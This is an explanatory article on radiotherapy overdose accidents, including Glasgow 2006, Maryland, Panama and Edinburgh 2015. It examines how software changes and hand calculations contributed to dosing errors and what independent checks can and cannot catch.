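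Event 31 is the more troubling of the two because the physicist had experience with the program. Whether the software already applied the correction depended on how the hospital had set it up, so asking a colleague who used the same program elsewhere would not have helped, and a general manual might not have either.

### Glasgow, 2006

A well-documented British case began with a software upgrade rather than a first computer. In January 2006, the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow gave 15-year-old Lisa Norris far too much radiation while treating her brain and spinal cord for a pineoblastoma, a rare brain tumor. The Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006) is the official report of the investigation, by an inspector authorized by Scottish ministers under the medical radiation regulations.

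The staff in Glasgow twice scaled the machine setting to the prescribed daily dose. They did not repeat a correction for distance or for a wedge.

Until May 2005, the department used its planning program, Eclipse, on its own. Planners always had it calculate for a standard dose of 1 Gy (100 cGy), so the printout gave the monitor units (MU) per gray. Staff then multiplied that number by the patient's daily dose in gray. If the printout gave 54 MU and the patient needed 1.75 Gy a day, the setting was 54 × 1.75, or 94.5 MU.

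In May 2005 the department upgraded to version 7 of Varis, the software package that included Eclipse, and then decided to connect Eclipse more fully to the package's other programs. Numbers could now pass electronically between programs instead of being copied by hand, which the investigation warned carried a high risk of error. To get the full benefit, planners began entering each patient's actual daily dose, and Eclipse printed the monitor units for that dose, so the software now did the multiplication.

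Treatments of the whole central nervous system were an exception. The department gave only four to six a year and still copied their data by hand onto a paper form. The form recorded monitor units per 100 cGy, as it had before the upgrade, but planners now had to calculate that value by dividing the printed number by the daily dose in gray.

The planner who prepared Norris's treatment in December 2005 copied the number without converting it. According to the blog Science 2.0, the form then showed 91 MU per 100 cGy where it should have shown 54. A radiographer multiplied by the daily dose, as usual, and got 91 × 1.75, or 159 MU, instead of 94.5. (Dividing 91 by 1.75 gives 52, not 54, so Eclipse had probably calculated this beam for slightly less than 1.75 Gy.)

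A setting of 159 MU is 68 percent too high, but the official overdose is 58 percent. The two figures are compatible if the official one compares the dose she received with the full planned course of 20 sessions of 1.75 Gy, or 35 Gy in all. Her treatment ran from 5 to 31 January, which included 19 weekdays. Nineteen sessions at the wrong setting would deliver about 56 Gy, which is 60 percent more than 35 Gy, and rounding in the figure of 54 could account for most of the remaining difference. The Scottish Government's report on the Edinburgh accident, in which the same inspector looked back at Glasgow, gives the intended dose as 30 Gy, but that does not fit 20 sessions of 1.75 Gy.

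### Why the checks passed it

Senior staff checked the plan and missed the error, according to Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*. The official investigation found that contributing factors included an inexperienced staff member, gaps in supervision and ineffective double checks.

Anyone who compared the form with the printout would have found the same number on both. The mistake was that the printout's figure was for the patient's daily dose, while the form's was supposed to be for 100 cGy. Repeating the radiographer's multiplication would have given 159 again, because the multiplication was correct. A calculation from the prescription and the machine's own tables would have given about 95 MU.

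The department also had little chance to learn from experience. It made only five whole-nervous-system plans between the upgrade and the discovery, all of which Epstein traces in *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?* using the official findings.

| Plan | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | The planner did not enter the prescribed dose, contrary to the new procedure | Correct |
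| November 2005 | The daily dose was exactly 100 cGy, so no conversion was needed | Correct |
| December 2005 (Norris) | The planner did not convert the number, and the checkers missed it | Overdose |
| January 2006 | A senior planner noticed that the units differed and converted the number | Correct |
| February 2006 | The planner did not convert the number | Colleagues found the error |

The first two plans came out right by luck, so for seven months nothing suggested that the form and the software no longer matched.

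The senior planner who got the January plan right had never planned this kind of treatment and did not know that the procedure had changed. Epstein suggests that this helped, because someone without a routine was more likely to read the labels. If so, inexperience cannot fully explain the December error. The planner had found a mismatch that could affect every patient treated this way, but nobody went back to Norris's form, and her treatment continued until the end of the month.

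In February, a radiographer asked why a plan was marked "Rejected" in the software. The status was unrelated to the error. The department marked these plans that way, and Epstein speculates that this was probably to stop the computer from sending the data on electronically. A senior planner looked at the plan again to answer the question and saw that the numbers were wrong.

Norris suffered serious radiation burns and died in October 2006, aged 16. Epstein and Science 2.0 list her death as a consequence of the accident, but the inspector attributed it to the tumor in a 2016 account.

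### One wrong entry, or a failure to test?

The official report named "a single erroneous entry" on the planning form as the principal cause, but Epstein thinks the accident happened because the department did not test the upgraded system with its own staff and forms before using it on patients. The report hardly mentions software testing, test cases or acceptance criteria. It also says the department decided after the upgrade to connect the programs, so Epstein asks whether any testing came before that decision and therefore covered a way of working the department then abandoned.

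Epstein supports this with a rough estimate of how likely the error was. The calculation starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable, then updates on the evidence. Epstein assumes that the department made no such errors in about 12 treatments before the upgrade, and counts four failures in the five plans after it. With this starting point, the average estimate is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two:

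(4 + 1) ÷ (17 + 2) = 26%

At four to six treatments a year, that means roughly one failure a year. Epstein concludes that trial runs would have exposed the problem. If the rate was 26 percent, five trial runs would have had a 78 percent chance of producing at least one failure, and 20 would almost certainly have produced one.

The estimate is weak because it includes treatments from before the upgrade, when the step that failed did not exist. It also counts August and November as failures, although both plans gave the right setting. Counting only wrong settings after the upgrade leaves two failures in five plans, and the same formula then gives 3 ÷ 7, or 43 percent. Five plans are too few for a precise estimate, but the corrected count strengthens the case for testing.

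Epstein's inference that no testing took place is less well supported. It is based on the near absence of testing from the report, and Epstein presents it as a belief. Epstein also argues that people who copy numbers by hand have many chances to notice something wrong, whereas electronic transfer spreads a bad entry everywhere. In Glasgow, though, the error arose in the one kind of treatment for which staff still copied numbers by hand. Several people could have noticed it in December, but none did. The hazard came from mixing the two methods, with staff copying numbers from a new electronic procedure onto an old paper form.

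It was reasonable for the inspector to concentrate on staff, supervision and procedures. The regulations behind the investigation cover patients who receive much more radiation than intended for reasons other than faulty equipment, and Epstein agrees that the software calculated correctly from what people entered. The report also recorded the upgrade, the change in how planners entered the dose, and the history of all five plans, and Epstein's criticism depends on those facts. But the report should have addressed more fully whether the department had tried out its new procedure before using it, since that is a question about procedures.

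Norris's form showed 91 because of the wrong entry, but that leaves open why the department relied on planners to remember an extra conversion for a handful of patients a year instead of changing the form to use the number that Eclipse now printed.

### Deciding who applies what

During commissioning, the physicist needs to establish whether the program applies each factor, what reference conditions the program uses, and whether a local setting can change this. The department then needs a written list of both the steps staff still do by hand and the old steps they must stop doing. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that new equipment can make old checks redundant, and that redundant steps distract staff from the ones that matter. A redundant correction is worse than a redundant check because it also changes the dose.

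A physicist can test most factors by changing one thing at a time. For example, the physicist can plan a beam, then add a wedge that lets through 60 percent of the radiation and plan it again for the same dose. If the monitor units rise by about two-thirds, the program includes the wedge factor. If the program corrects for distance, moving the skin from 100 cm to 90 cm while keeping the tumor at the same depth should lower the monitor units by about a fifth. Changing the prescription from 1 Gy to 2 Gy shows what dose the printed number refers to. If the monitor units double, the program has already multiplied by the prescribed dose.

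That last test takes a few minutes, and it would have given different results in Glasgow before and after the change in procedure. On its own it would not have prevented the accident, because the planners were supposed to know that the printout had changed, and the second multiplication happened later, on paper. Someone also had to take an imaginary patient through the whole process, from the prescription to the number the radiographer enters, and compare the result with a separate calculation or a measurement. The daily dose would have to differ from 1 Gy, or the test would have passed by luck, as the November plan did.

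International advice has moved toward testing the whole process. *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009), a draft from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), calls for commissioning to cover software, procedures and entire processes as well as machines. It also calls for hospitals to recommission after software updates and examine how the updates affect related processes. Suppliers must give correct information, but the hospital remains responsible for the dose. That division makes sense given Event 31, because a supplier may not know how each hospital has set up the program.

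This advice is hard to follow in full because planning software changes often, and a department cannot repeat months of measurements after every update. Staff could rerun a short set of standard test plans after each change and compare the results with the old ones, which would catch many changes in what the program includes. They would still have to fill in the forms to catch a mismatch with the paperwork.

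### What British incident reports show

British hospitals voluntarily report radiotherapy errors and near misses to a national system. *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting*, an analysis by Public Health England, looked at the "unseen pathway", which is work patients do not normally see, such as installing equipment, checking machines and making shielding. Of 63,078 reports from August 2009 to June 2020, 9,680 involved this work. Most of these concerned imaging faults, such as a failed scan that had to be repeated. Excluding those left 3,330 reports.

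Only 32 of these were about commissioning, but five of them (16 percent) were serious enough that hospitals had to notify the authorities, compared with 64 of the 3,330 overall (1.9 percent). Five cases are too few to support an exact ratio, but the difference is plausible because an error made while setting up a system can affect every patient treated with it.

One of the commissioning reports describes an error in the table that a planning system uses to convert CT scans into tissue densities. Someone had entered a wrong value for dense bone, which routine quality checks found. The error lowered doses by an estimated 0.5 percent or less in most cases and less than 1 percent in all cases, and an expert panel expected no significant effect on patients. Only one person in the department had completed the training for commissioning, which the analysis lists as a contributory factor.

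The analysis also scored several commissioning risks by likelihood and consequence. Incorrect updates to charts or tables after commissioning scored highest, ahead of missing measurements and treating a patient with a beam energy not yet commissioned. Its recommended precautions include a procedure for commissioning updates, more than one person competent to do each test, a second expert to check reference data, and involving the people who will use the system. Involving users is relevant to Glasgow, where the radiographers who multiplied by the daily dose could have told a tester how they used the number on the form.

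The UK Health Security Agency's more recent *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report* covers 22,113 reports that hospitals and inspectors submitted for 2022 and 2023. Of the incidents reported, 350 were serious enough that hospitals had to notify the authorities, and only 100 of those affected treatment rather than imaging. These 100 commonly affected one session of a course, so staff could often make up for the error in later sessions. An unnoticed double correction is harder to repair because it recurs at every session.

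These counts do not measure how often staff apply a factor twice. Reporting is voluntary, and a rise in reports may mean that staff are reporting more rather than making more mistakes. The commissioning category also covers many other kinds of error, and it would miss a case like Glasgow, which belongs there, if the hospital classified it as a planning mistake. Public Health England cautions that a hospital may file only one report for a commissioning error that affected many patients, so a case the size of North Staffordshire could count as one.

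## What have hand calculations caught that planning computers missed?

A technologist practicing hand calculation for a certification exam worked through some of a hospital's past treatments and found that the planning computer's results were wrong. Twelve treatments were off by 10 to 27 percent. The case is Event 30 in the IAEA's collection of radiotherapy accidents.

Even the smallest of these errors was well above the usual difference between hand and computer calculations, which is about 3 percent. But the technologist found them by luck, while preparing for an exam, after the patients had already been treated.

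A hand calculation also exposed the double wedge correction in Event 23, again after patients had received the wrong dose. In the other cases below, nobody did the calculation in time, and the claim that it would have caught the error rests on investigators' judgment or on arithmetic done afterward.

In Event 24, wrong beam data in a planning system led to a 15 percent overdose, and the staff checked none of the plans by hand. A patient prescribed 50 Gy would have received 57.5 Gy. A hand calculation from the department's original measurements would have exposed the error, because it would have given a setting about 13 percent lower than the computer's. If the checker had used tables printed from the planning system, the result would have matched the computer's, because the tables would have contained the same wrong data.

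### An outdated file in Maryland

In March 1987, Sacred Heart Hospital in Cumberland, Maryland, replaced the cobalt source in its treatment machine with a stronger one. The hospital then had to enter the new strength in the computer files used to calculate treatment times. One file covered brain treatments with trimmer bars, metal bars that sharpen the edges of a beam. *Review of Therapy Misadministrations That Involved Multiple Patients* (Black, 1989), a technical review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that a physician said the hospital would no longer use trimmer bars, so the physician and the consulting physicist agreed to leave that file unchanged.

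Some months later the hospital began using trimmer bars again. By then it had a different consulting firm, and the old file was still on the computer. The file gave treatment times for the old, weaker source, so 33 patients received doses 75 percent too high, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-93* (1988).

If the source is 75 percent stronger than the computer's file assumes, the computer calculates 3.5 minutes for a treatment that should take 2. Dividing the prescribed dose by the new source's output, with the usual correction for depth, would have given 2 minutes. The physicist had the new output and had used it to update the other files. Ortiz and colleagues note that nobody did a second or manual check of the dose calculation.

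According to the IAEA, therapy staff noticed reddened skin on several patients and occasionally raised it with the oncologist, who judged the reactions normal. The error lasted about 13 months, until October 1988, when the consulting physicist heard of the problem and found the file. By the time the authorities were notified, 20 of the 33 patients had died, but that number does not measure the harm, since many people with cancer in the brain would have died within that time anyway. Black describes the treatments as palliative, given for relief and not cure.

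Leaving the outdated file in place was reasonable only if nobody could open it again. Deleting it would have prevented the accident without any checking, but a hospital can delete only the files it knows are out of date. A hand calculation for each patient would have protected the hospital even though it had forgotten about the file.

### Panama, 2000–01

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional in Panama treated about 1,100 people with radiotherapy in 2000. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes a department with two physicists and one cobalt machine, which treated 70 to 80 patients a day between six in the morning and nine at night. For pelvic cancers, the staff usually aimed four beams at the tumor, from the front, back and both sides. Metal blocks in the beams shielded healthy tissue.

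To include a block in a plan, a physicist traced its outline on an electronic tablet, closed the outline, and entered the share of radiation the block let through, which was 5 percent. The part of the planning system that drew isodose curves accepted at most four blocks per beam, but some patients with cervical cancer needed a fifth, in the center, to protect tissue affected by earlier surgery. Until an oncologist asked for isodose curves, the physicists used another part of the system for these patients, which accepted more than four blocks but calculated the dose at only one point.

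At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the computer plan. This made the dose a few percent too low, because the program counted scattered radiation from tissue that the omitted block actually shielded. They knew about this error and accepted it for the time being.

In August 2000 the physicists found a way to enter all the blocks at once. They traced one loop along the blocks' inner edges, then another along the outer edges, and the program treated everything between the loops as a single block. This was also quicker, so they began using it for plans with only four blocks.

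The program accepted these outlines without a warning and printed a diagram with every block in the right place, but it calculated the wrong dose. The IAEA team later reproduced the fault with a beam 15 cm square and a block in each corner. Blocks in the corners should hardly change the dose along the middle of the beam, and they hardly changed the calculated dose when the team traced them one at a time. But when the team traced them as two loops in the same direction, the program calculated only half the correct dose at a depth of 10 cm. It therefore doubled the treatment time to deliver the prescribed dose.

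The error occurred regardless of the number and size of the blocks, even with one small corner block traced with two loops. But if the second loop ran in the opposite direction to the first, the treatment time came out essentially right. Nobody had written the new method down, so staff sometimes traced the loops in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, and some patients received the correct dose by chance.

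Specialists from the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston visited in April 2001 but could not fully explain the fault. They suspected that the program failed to count scattered radiation when a user entered the blocks in a certain way. The manual gave the limit of four blocks but no instructions for tracing them. A later passage stated that the direction of an outline did not affect the calculation, so a physicist who had read it would have had some reason to trust the shortcut. The manual also instructed users to verify all results independently.

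The hospital had a double check in which one physicist copied the treatment times from the printout to the patient's chart and another checked and signed the copy, but neither recalculated the times. In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhea and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists went through the charts and found nothing wrong; the printout and the chart had the same wrong number, as in Glasgow five years later.

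More patients became ill in December. The physicists began looking for a cause in February 2001 and found the wrong treatment times in March. They then confirmed the error by measuring the dose in a water tank.

Outside auditors had visited in February 2001, while the department was still using the shortcut. They planned treatments with an open beam, a wedged beam and a beam with one block, delivered them to a water tank, and measured doses within 2.1 percent of the prescription. Nobody told them about the new way of entering blocks, so they did not test it. Auditors in 1999 had also recalculated treatment times by hand for some randomly chosen patients and found agreement within 1 percent. Repeating those hand calculations in 2001 might have exposed the error, but only if the sample included an affected patient. The fault affected 28 of about 500 patients treated in the period, so a random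 sample of ten charts would have had a 44 percent chance of including at least one.

By the end of May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died. The IAEA's doctors concluded that radiation had caused or probably caused five of the deaths. They attributed one to cancer and had too little information to judge the other two. They expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some possibly fatal. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, later counted nine deaths and put the overdoses at 20 to 100 percent. The low end is consistent with a patient who had six sessions at the hospital and finished the treatment elsewhere.

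### A hand estimate for one patient

One of the patients who died was a woman with cervical cancer. The hospital stopped her treatment after 16 sessions because she had diarrhea and dehydration. The IAEA's data on her treatment are enough for the kind of rough check that nobody did at the time.

In January 2001 the cobalt source gave about 1.75 Gy per minute just under the skin in a standard beam. The woman's beams were larger than standard, which raised the dose rate by 5 percent for the front and back beams and 2 percent for the side beams. The tray that held the blocks let through 98.2 percent of the radiation. At the depth of the tumor, 51 percent of the dose remained from the front and back beams and 30 percent from the side beams, which crossed more tissue. All the beams used the standard source-skin distance, so they needed no inverse-square correction.

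| Beam | Dose rate at the tumor | Time on the chart | Dose per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.92 Gy per minute | 1.32 min | 1.21 Gy |
| Back | 0.92 Gy per minute | 1.32 min | 1.21 Gy |
| Right side | 0.53 Gy per minute | 1.33 min | 0.70 Gy |
| Left side | 0.53 Gy per minute | 1.33 min | 0.70 Gy |

The total is 3.82 Gy per session, while a normal session delivers about 2 Gy. One minute from each of the four beams gives 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.53 + 0.53, or 2.9 Gy, so a 2 Gy session needs about 0.69 minutes, or 41 seconds, per beam rather than the 79 seconds on the chart.

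Rougher numbers would have been good enough. Someone who took the output as 1.8 Gy per minute, and assumed that the tumor received half the dose from the front and back beams and 30 percent from the side beams, would also have got about 0.7 minutes. The blocks barely affect the result, because shielding the corners only reduces the effective size of the front beam from 15 cm square to 13.5 cm square. The estimate would not have required knowing anything about loops, or even that the department had changed its method.

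The staff could also have compared treatment times between patients. The IAEA checked ten people the hospital had treated for prostate or cervical cancer at around the same time without the shortcut. Their times ranged from 0.25 to 0.9 minutes per beam and were mostly near 0.6. The technologists who set the timer apparently did not notice that some patients were treated for twice as long as others with similar diseases. Many of the treatments took place in the evening, with only a technologist present.

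Looking for unusual treatment times is a weaker check than calculating them, because the overdosed patients' times overlapped with those of other patients. One overdosed patient, a man with rectal cancer, had times between 0.56 and 0.94 minutes. A patient with cervical cancer whose plan did not use the shortcut had 0.8 minutes on all four beams. The man's times would not have looked strange on a list, but by the IAEA's calculation they gave 2.7 Gy per session.

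The hospital treated 1,100 patients a year, or four or five new patients each working day, and checking every plan by hand would have been a burden for two physicists. The shortcut produced wrong times for only about one new patient a week. Requiring staff to check the first few plans by hand after any change in method would have added very little work.

The hospital's physicists had done such a check when the planning system arrived in 1993, comparing its treatment times for typical cases with times they calculated by hand. They kept no records of those tests, and the comparison did not become routine.

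### Errors that began in the hand calculation

In most of the American regulator's files from the 1980s, the computer was right and the person was wrong. The Panama and Maryland cases, by contrast, suggest that hand calculation guards against wrong results from computers.

Since November 1980, the NRC had required the hospitals it licensed to report radiotherapy errors. Black counted 64 reports in eight years, 62 of which concerned one patient each. The other two, a set of wrongly measured wedge factors and an error in using a planning computer, together affected 74 people, more than half of all the patients in the reports. Black then added four computer-related events that the NRC knew of from other sources. Those four and the reported planning-computer error involved 108 patients in total.

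| Hospital | Patients | Fault | Error in dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumberland, Maryland, 1987–88 | 33 | Outdated source strength in a computer file | 75% too high |
| Two hospitals in New York State, to 1987 | 23 treatments | One consultant's mistakes, many in hand calculations from computer output | Over 10% |
| Marquette, Michigan, 1985–86 | 21 | Wrong method for turning computer output into treatment time | About 15% too low |
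| Rochester, New York, 1988 | 14 | Wedge correction by hand after the computer had begun to apply it | Up to 81% too high |
| Albuquerque, New Mexico, 1977–79 | 18 | Conversion factor for implanted seeds applied twice | Unneeded extra radiation for some |

Black called errors of this kind systematic because the same mistake recurs in many or all of a hospital's cases, and found that they went undetected for relatively long periods. The risk was highest after a hospital changed its radioactive source or its planning program. It also rose when a user misunderstood the program and used its output in a hand calculation, or when a hospital relied on outside consultants who communicated poorly with its staff. The Maryland case involved both a new source and a change of consultants.

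In the other four events, staff made errors when converting the computer's output into a treatment time or a total dose. The Rochester event followed the pattern described in the previous section almost exactly. In April 1988 someone changed the computer's wedge file so that the program applied the correction itself, but staff kept applying it by hand. A second correction gives an 81 percent overdose for a wedge that lets through 55 percent of the beam.

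The New York consultant also worked at a third hospital, where the planning system calculated the treatment time itself, and reviewers found no reportable errors there. Having the computer do more of the work remedied this kind of mistake.

These errors are consistent with the case for hand checks, because the New York and Michigan staff were finishing a calculation that the computer had started, so their arithmetic could not test its result. A separate calculation from the prescription would have checked both the program's result and the staff's arithmetic. At Marquette, an outside organization found the error while reviewing hospital records in April 1988, 18 months after the last affected treatment. In New York, a colleague found the first mistake while revising a plan during the consultant's vacation. In both cases, it helped that a second person with no stake in the original answer looked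 at the work.

Black attributed the four events to a lack of training and procedures, and suspected that badly labeled programs had contributed. The review ended by calling for further assessment of computers in treatment planning, a modest request given that five events had affected more than a hundred people.

### What accident files leave out

The evidence that a hand check would have worked is strongest for Panama, because hand calculations were later done for the same patients. In March 2001, Panama's health ministry sent one patient's data to the Pan American Health Organization, which estimated a dose of about 94 Gy. In April the organization calculated the patients' doses by hand and confirmed the overexposure. The IAEA team did the same for all 28 patients in May. For Maryland and Event 24, the claim depends on assuming that the checker would have used the right tables.

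Hand calculations could not have caught some of the worst accidents. A careful calculation from the machine's own tables could have exposed only three of the eight major cases that Ortiz and colleagues describe: North Staffordshire, Maryland and Panama. In an American case from 1974 to 1976, someone drew a cobalt source's decay curve too steeply, so the source was stronger than the staff believed. The overdoses grew to 50 percent and affected 426 patients. In Costa Rica in 1996, a misread timer during calibration made treatment times about 60 percent too long for 115 patients. A second person calculating by hand would have used the same wrong curve or output, so finding these errors required measuring the beam. The remaining three cases involved faulty accelerator software, a bad repair, and a radioactive source that stayed inside a patient. The dose calculation was not at fault in any of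 them.

A check can also fail because its reference is wrong. A Federal Register notice (1994) describes a planning system in which someone had deleted the data for cesium brachytherapy sources and later replaced them with unsuitable figures. The resulting dose tables were wrong by as much as 20 to 25 percent. Staff compared the computer's output with a reference table, but that table was also incorrect, and they used it to adjust the output. An NRC inspection report (1994) on what may be the same episode traced six overdoses to a failure to verify computer-generated tables adequately. A medical consultant expected no long-term harm because the doses were within the range that doctors commonly prescribe.

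False alarms can also harm patients. In Albuquerque, the computer gave the dose rate from radioactive seeds in the prostate, and a person converted it into a total dose. Because of the double conversion, the total looked too low. Doctors used an accelerator to make up the supposed shortfall, giving some patients radiation they did not need, until urologists questioned the severe reactions. A disagreement between a hand calculation and a plan does not show which is wrong, and staff who assume the computer is wrong can turn a correct treatment into an overdose.

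These cases don't show how often hand checks succeed. If a physicist recalculates a treatment time, finds it doubled and corrects it before the patient is treated, no accident is recorded. Suppose 100 plans contain a serious error and hand checks catch 90 of them. The accident file would then contain ten cases, all of which a hand check had missed. At hospitals that check nothing, the same plans would cause 100 accidents. Investigators could write after each one that a hand check might have prevented it, but neither file would show that the checks caught 90 percent of the errors.

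In the same invented example, if only 1 percent of the correct plans differed from the hand calculation by more than the permitted amount, staff would have to investigate 999 false alarms to find the 90 real errors. Staff who find that the computer was right in eleven of every twelve investigations may stop checking carefully. Accident files cannot show how common false alarms are, because nobody reports a discrepancy that turned out to be harmless.

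The American files also leave out errors with linear accelerators. The NRC licenses radioactive materials and not accelerators, so its reporting rule did not cover them. The NRC also counted only doses that were wrong by more than 10 percent. Reviewers in New York found further mistakes in the same consultant's plans that fell below that limit and were not counted in the total.

In *ICRP publication 112* (2009), the final version of its advice on new treatment technologies, the ICRP counts independent calculation of treatment times and monitor units among the lessons of past accidents. It also calls such lessons "necessary but not sufficient" for new technologies and urges hospitals to share their near misses. A successful hand check would appear in near-miss reports only if the person who found the error filed one instead of just correcting the number. A later section covers studies that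 avoid this problem by measuring how many of a known number of errors a check detects.

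## Have staff lost the skill of calculating doses by hand?

Staff can stop calculating doses by hand, lose the skill to do it correctly, or lose the understanding needed to explain why a hand calculation and a computer disagree. These losses can happen separately, although people often call them all deskilling. For example, a physicist who has not worked out a dose from tables in ten years may still be able to. A radiographer who fills in the same calculation form every week may have no idea what to do when the software gives half the number they got.

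Staff clearly do fewer hand calculations than they used to. Whether they have also become worse at them is much harder to tell, because no published study appears to have compared how well radiotherapy staff calculate by hand now with how well they did in the past. The best evidence on how well staff understand dose calculations comes from a 2015 accident in Edinburgh, in which the hand calculation was wrong and the computer's was right.

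### Who still does the sums

When staff did every calculation from lookup tables, a second person checked each one by repeating it, according to *Verification of monitor unit calculations for non-IMRT clinical radiotherapy*, a report by Stern, Heaton and colleagues for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Two people therefore practised calculating by hand for each patient. In many departments, programs now do both calculations, so some staff have no reason to use the tables.

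Staff still use the complete hand method for a few kinds of treatment. One is low-energy X-ray treatment, also called kilovoltage radiotherapy, whose beams are too weak to reach deep tumors. Doctors use it mostly for skin cancer. The calculation needs only a dose at or near the skin, a factor for the applicator that shapes the beam, and an inverse-square correction if there is a small gap between the applicator and the patient.

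Palmer, Brimelow and colleagues (2025), in *A review of kilovoltage radiotherapy treatment in the United Kingdom*, surveyed all 68 UK radiotherapy physics departments in early 2024, and 62 replied. Half of the centers giving kilovoltage treatment now calculate monitor units with software, up from 36 percent in a 2016 survey, and roughly half still use tables. About 35 centers answered the questions on calculation, so the rise is about five centers in eight years.

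All of these centers have someone calculate each dose a second time. Half of them use a different method for the second calculation, such as checking a computer program's result with a table. In the rest, a second person repeats the first calculation. Palmer and colleagues recommend two independent methods everywhere and consider calculation software desirable, so hand calculation will probably become even less common.

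The survey also suggests that staff at some centers get little practice at calculating doses by hand. Centers treated between 7 and 436 patients a year this way, with a median of about 90, and ten centers treated fewer than 50. Radiographers do the first calculation at about two-thirds of centers. At a center with seven patients a year, two calculations per patient make 14, so if seven radiographers took turns, each would do two a year. That may be too few for anyone to stay fluent, even though the center still does the calculations routinely.

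### Two radiographers, one omission

The patient in Edinburgh had multiple myeloma, a cancer of cells in the bone marrow, and a collapsed vertebra in the neck. Radiotherapy was meant to relieve the pain and disability caused by a bone fragment. A single beam from behind would have left the body through the mouth and might have damaged the salivary glands, so the oncologist prescribed two opposed beams, one from each side of the neck. Together they were to give 20 Gy in five daily fractions, with 2 Gy from each beam each day.

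On the morning of 14 September 2015, the day treatment began, a radiographer whom the Scottish Government's report calls Radiographer A calculated the machine setting by hand. The percentage depth dose for one beam was 82.6 percent at the depth of the vertebra. The department's method required planners to double this figure for two beams. Radiographer A forgot to double it but did every other step correctly.

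| Step | Correct | What Radiographer A wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage depth dose used | 165.2% | 82.6% |
| Dose near the skin, each side | 1,211 cGy | 2,422 cGy |
| Monitor units per beam, whole course | 1,232 | 2,464 |
| Monitor units per beam, each day | 246 | 493 |

Radiographer B then repeated the calculation at a different desk in the same room. The two did not discuss it until both had finished, and the inspector found no reason to doubt their account. But Radiographer B used the same prescription sheet, similar tables and the same method, and left out the same step.

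Two years earlier, the department might have avoided this error. Until the autumn of 2013, it used two of its own programs, "T" and "Check", to help with calculating and checking. When new accelerators arrived, staff were unsure whether "T" was valid for them, and radiographers were told in a memo to do both calculations from the tables. With both done by hand, the department lost a difference in method that might have exposed the error. The Scottish Government's inspector thought it "highly unlikely" that two different methods with separate data would have given the same wrong answer.

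### How the software came to agree

A third radiographer entered the prescription and the 493 MU into the department's records system, which passed them to RadCalc, a commercial program for checking monitor units. RadCalc calculated its own setting from the prescription. The department accepted a difference of up to 2.5 percent, but 493 was about twice RadCalc's figure. That figure must have been close to 244 MU, because RadCalc later gave 488 when someone doubled its input.

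The radiographers concluded that RadCalc had failed. A fourth radiographer could not reconcile the numbers, so the group called in a physicist from the planning section, and nobody went back to the hand calculation.

Someone changed the intended dose from each beam from 200 cGy to 400 cGy, but the inspector never established who or when. Two of the radiographers accepted that they might have changed something on that screen but did not remember doing so, and the physicist was fairly certain of not having touched those figures. After the change, RadCalc gave 488 MU, within 1 percent of the hand-calculated 493 MU. The staff took this as proof that the hand calculation was right.

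The altered input repeated the original mistake in another form. With 400 cGy from each side, the program calculated for 800 cGy a day instead of 400. When the inspector's team reproduced the change, the program displayed an alert that the beams' combined dose exceeded the prescription by 100 percent. A screen the department had saved also showed 200 percent in a box that should have shown 100. The physicist recalled that the alert sometimes appeared in plans with several reference points, "so on that basis it didn't ring alarm bells". The alert also disappeared whenever the user moved to another screen and back.

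The written instructions for RadCalc probably contributed. For this treatment, staff had to copy one of the program's reference points, move the copy to the middle of the neck by editing its coordinates, and enter distances and doses by hand. One entry was "the prescribed dose per fraction", but the instructions didn't specify whether that meant the dose from one beam or both. The department had rewritten the instructions in February 2015 but had not retrained staff. The physicist started with an older personal method, realized that the procedure had changed, and started again with the new instructions.

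The radiographers at the machine were the last people who could have stopped the treatment. According to the Scottish Government, experienced staff usually have a feel for how many monitor units a hand-calculated treatment needs, even an uncommon one. These radiographers were occupied with positioning a patient who was difficult to position and checking the daily images. The patient received 40 Gy instead of 20, and the department found the error while completing the paperwork on 29 September, 11 days after the final session. The inspector judged serious harm to be a significant possibility and found that none of the staff had been negligent.

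A hand calculation would have revealed the wrong computer result in Panama and Maryland, but in Edinburgh the patient would have received almost exactly the right dose if staff had disregarded both hand calculations and used RadCalc's first answer.

### Had they forgotten how?

The inspector thought forgetting was the likely cause, and warned that "learning that is not reinforced by regular practice can be forgotten". From 2012 to 2015 the department planned 181 treatments of the neck vertebrae. Of these, 121 used a single beam from behind, which needs no doubling, 53 used opposed beams with the skin at 100 cm, as in this case, and seven were isocentric. Radiographer A estimated having done about five of the opposed-beam plans in four years, and Radiographer B between three and eight, all correctly.

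Both radiographers considered the calculation easy, so neither looked at the written procedure. The inspector also criticized the method itself, which involved doubling a percentage from 82.6 to 165.2. Most people would naturally give each beam half the dose and then correct for depth, and the two radiographers knew that method. Doubling the percentage is harder to make sense of, and nothing looks wrong on the page if a planner leaves it at 82.6. Both said they would have been less likely to make the mistake if the department had told them to split the dose. The inspector drew up a new form that starts with each beam's share, 1,000 cGy, and divides it by 0.826.

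"Lost skill" only partly describes this error. The radiographers had done the calculation correctly before, could explain it afterward, and made no other mistake. It looks more like they slipped into the single-beam routine, which they needed far more often. The report also gives no earlier error rate to compare theirs with.

The evidence that the practice had declined is stronger. Edinburgh once kept the skin at a fixed distance from the radiation source whenever it used beams from both sides. It later switched to isocentric treatment for everything except the neck and the whole brain, which staff told the inspector were left unchanged for "historical reasons". Mistakes are likely when a department keeps an old technique for a few patients, because staff remember it as simple but rarely use it. Switching those two treatments as well would have removed the problem more reliably than extra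 practice.

Bad luck could also have played a part. Suppose each radiographer independently forgot to double in one plan out of ten. Both would forget in one plan out of 100, and the chance of this happening at least once in 53 plans would be 41 percent. If each forgot in one plan out of 20, the chance would be 12 percent. At any given rate, the real chance was probably higher, because the two radiographers had the same reasons to forget.

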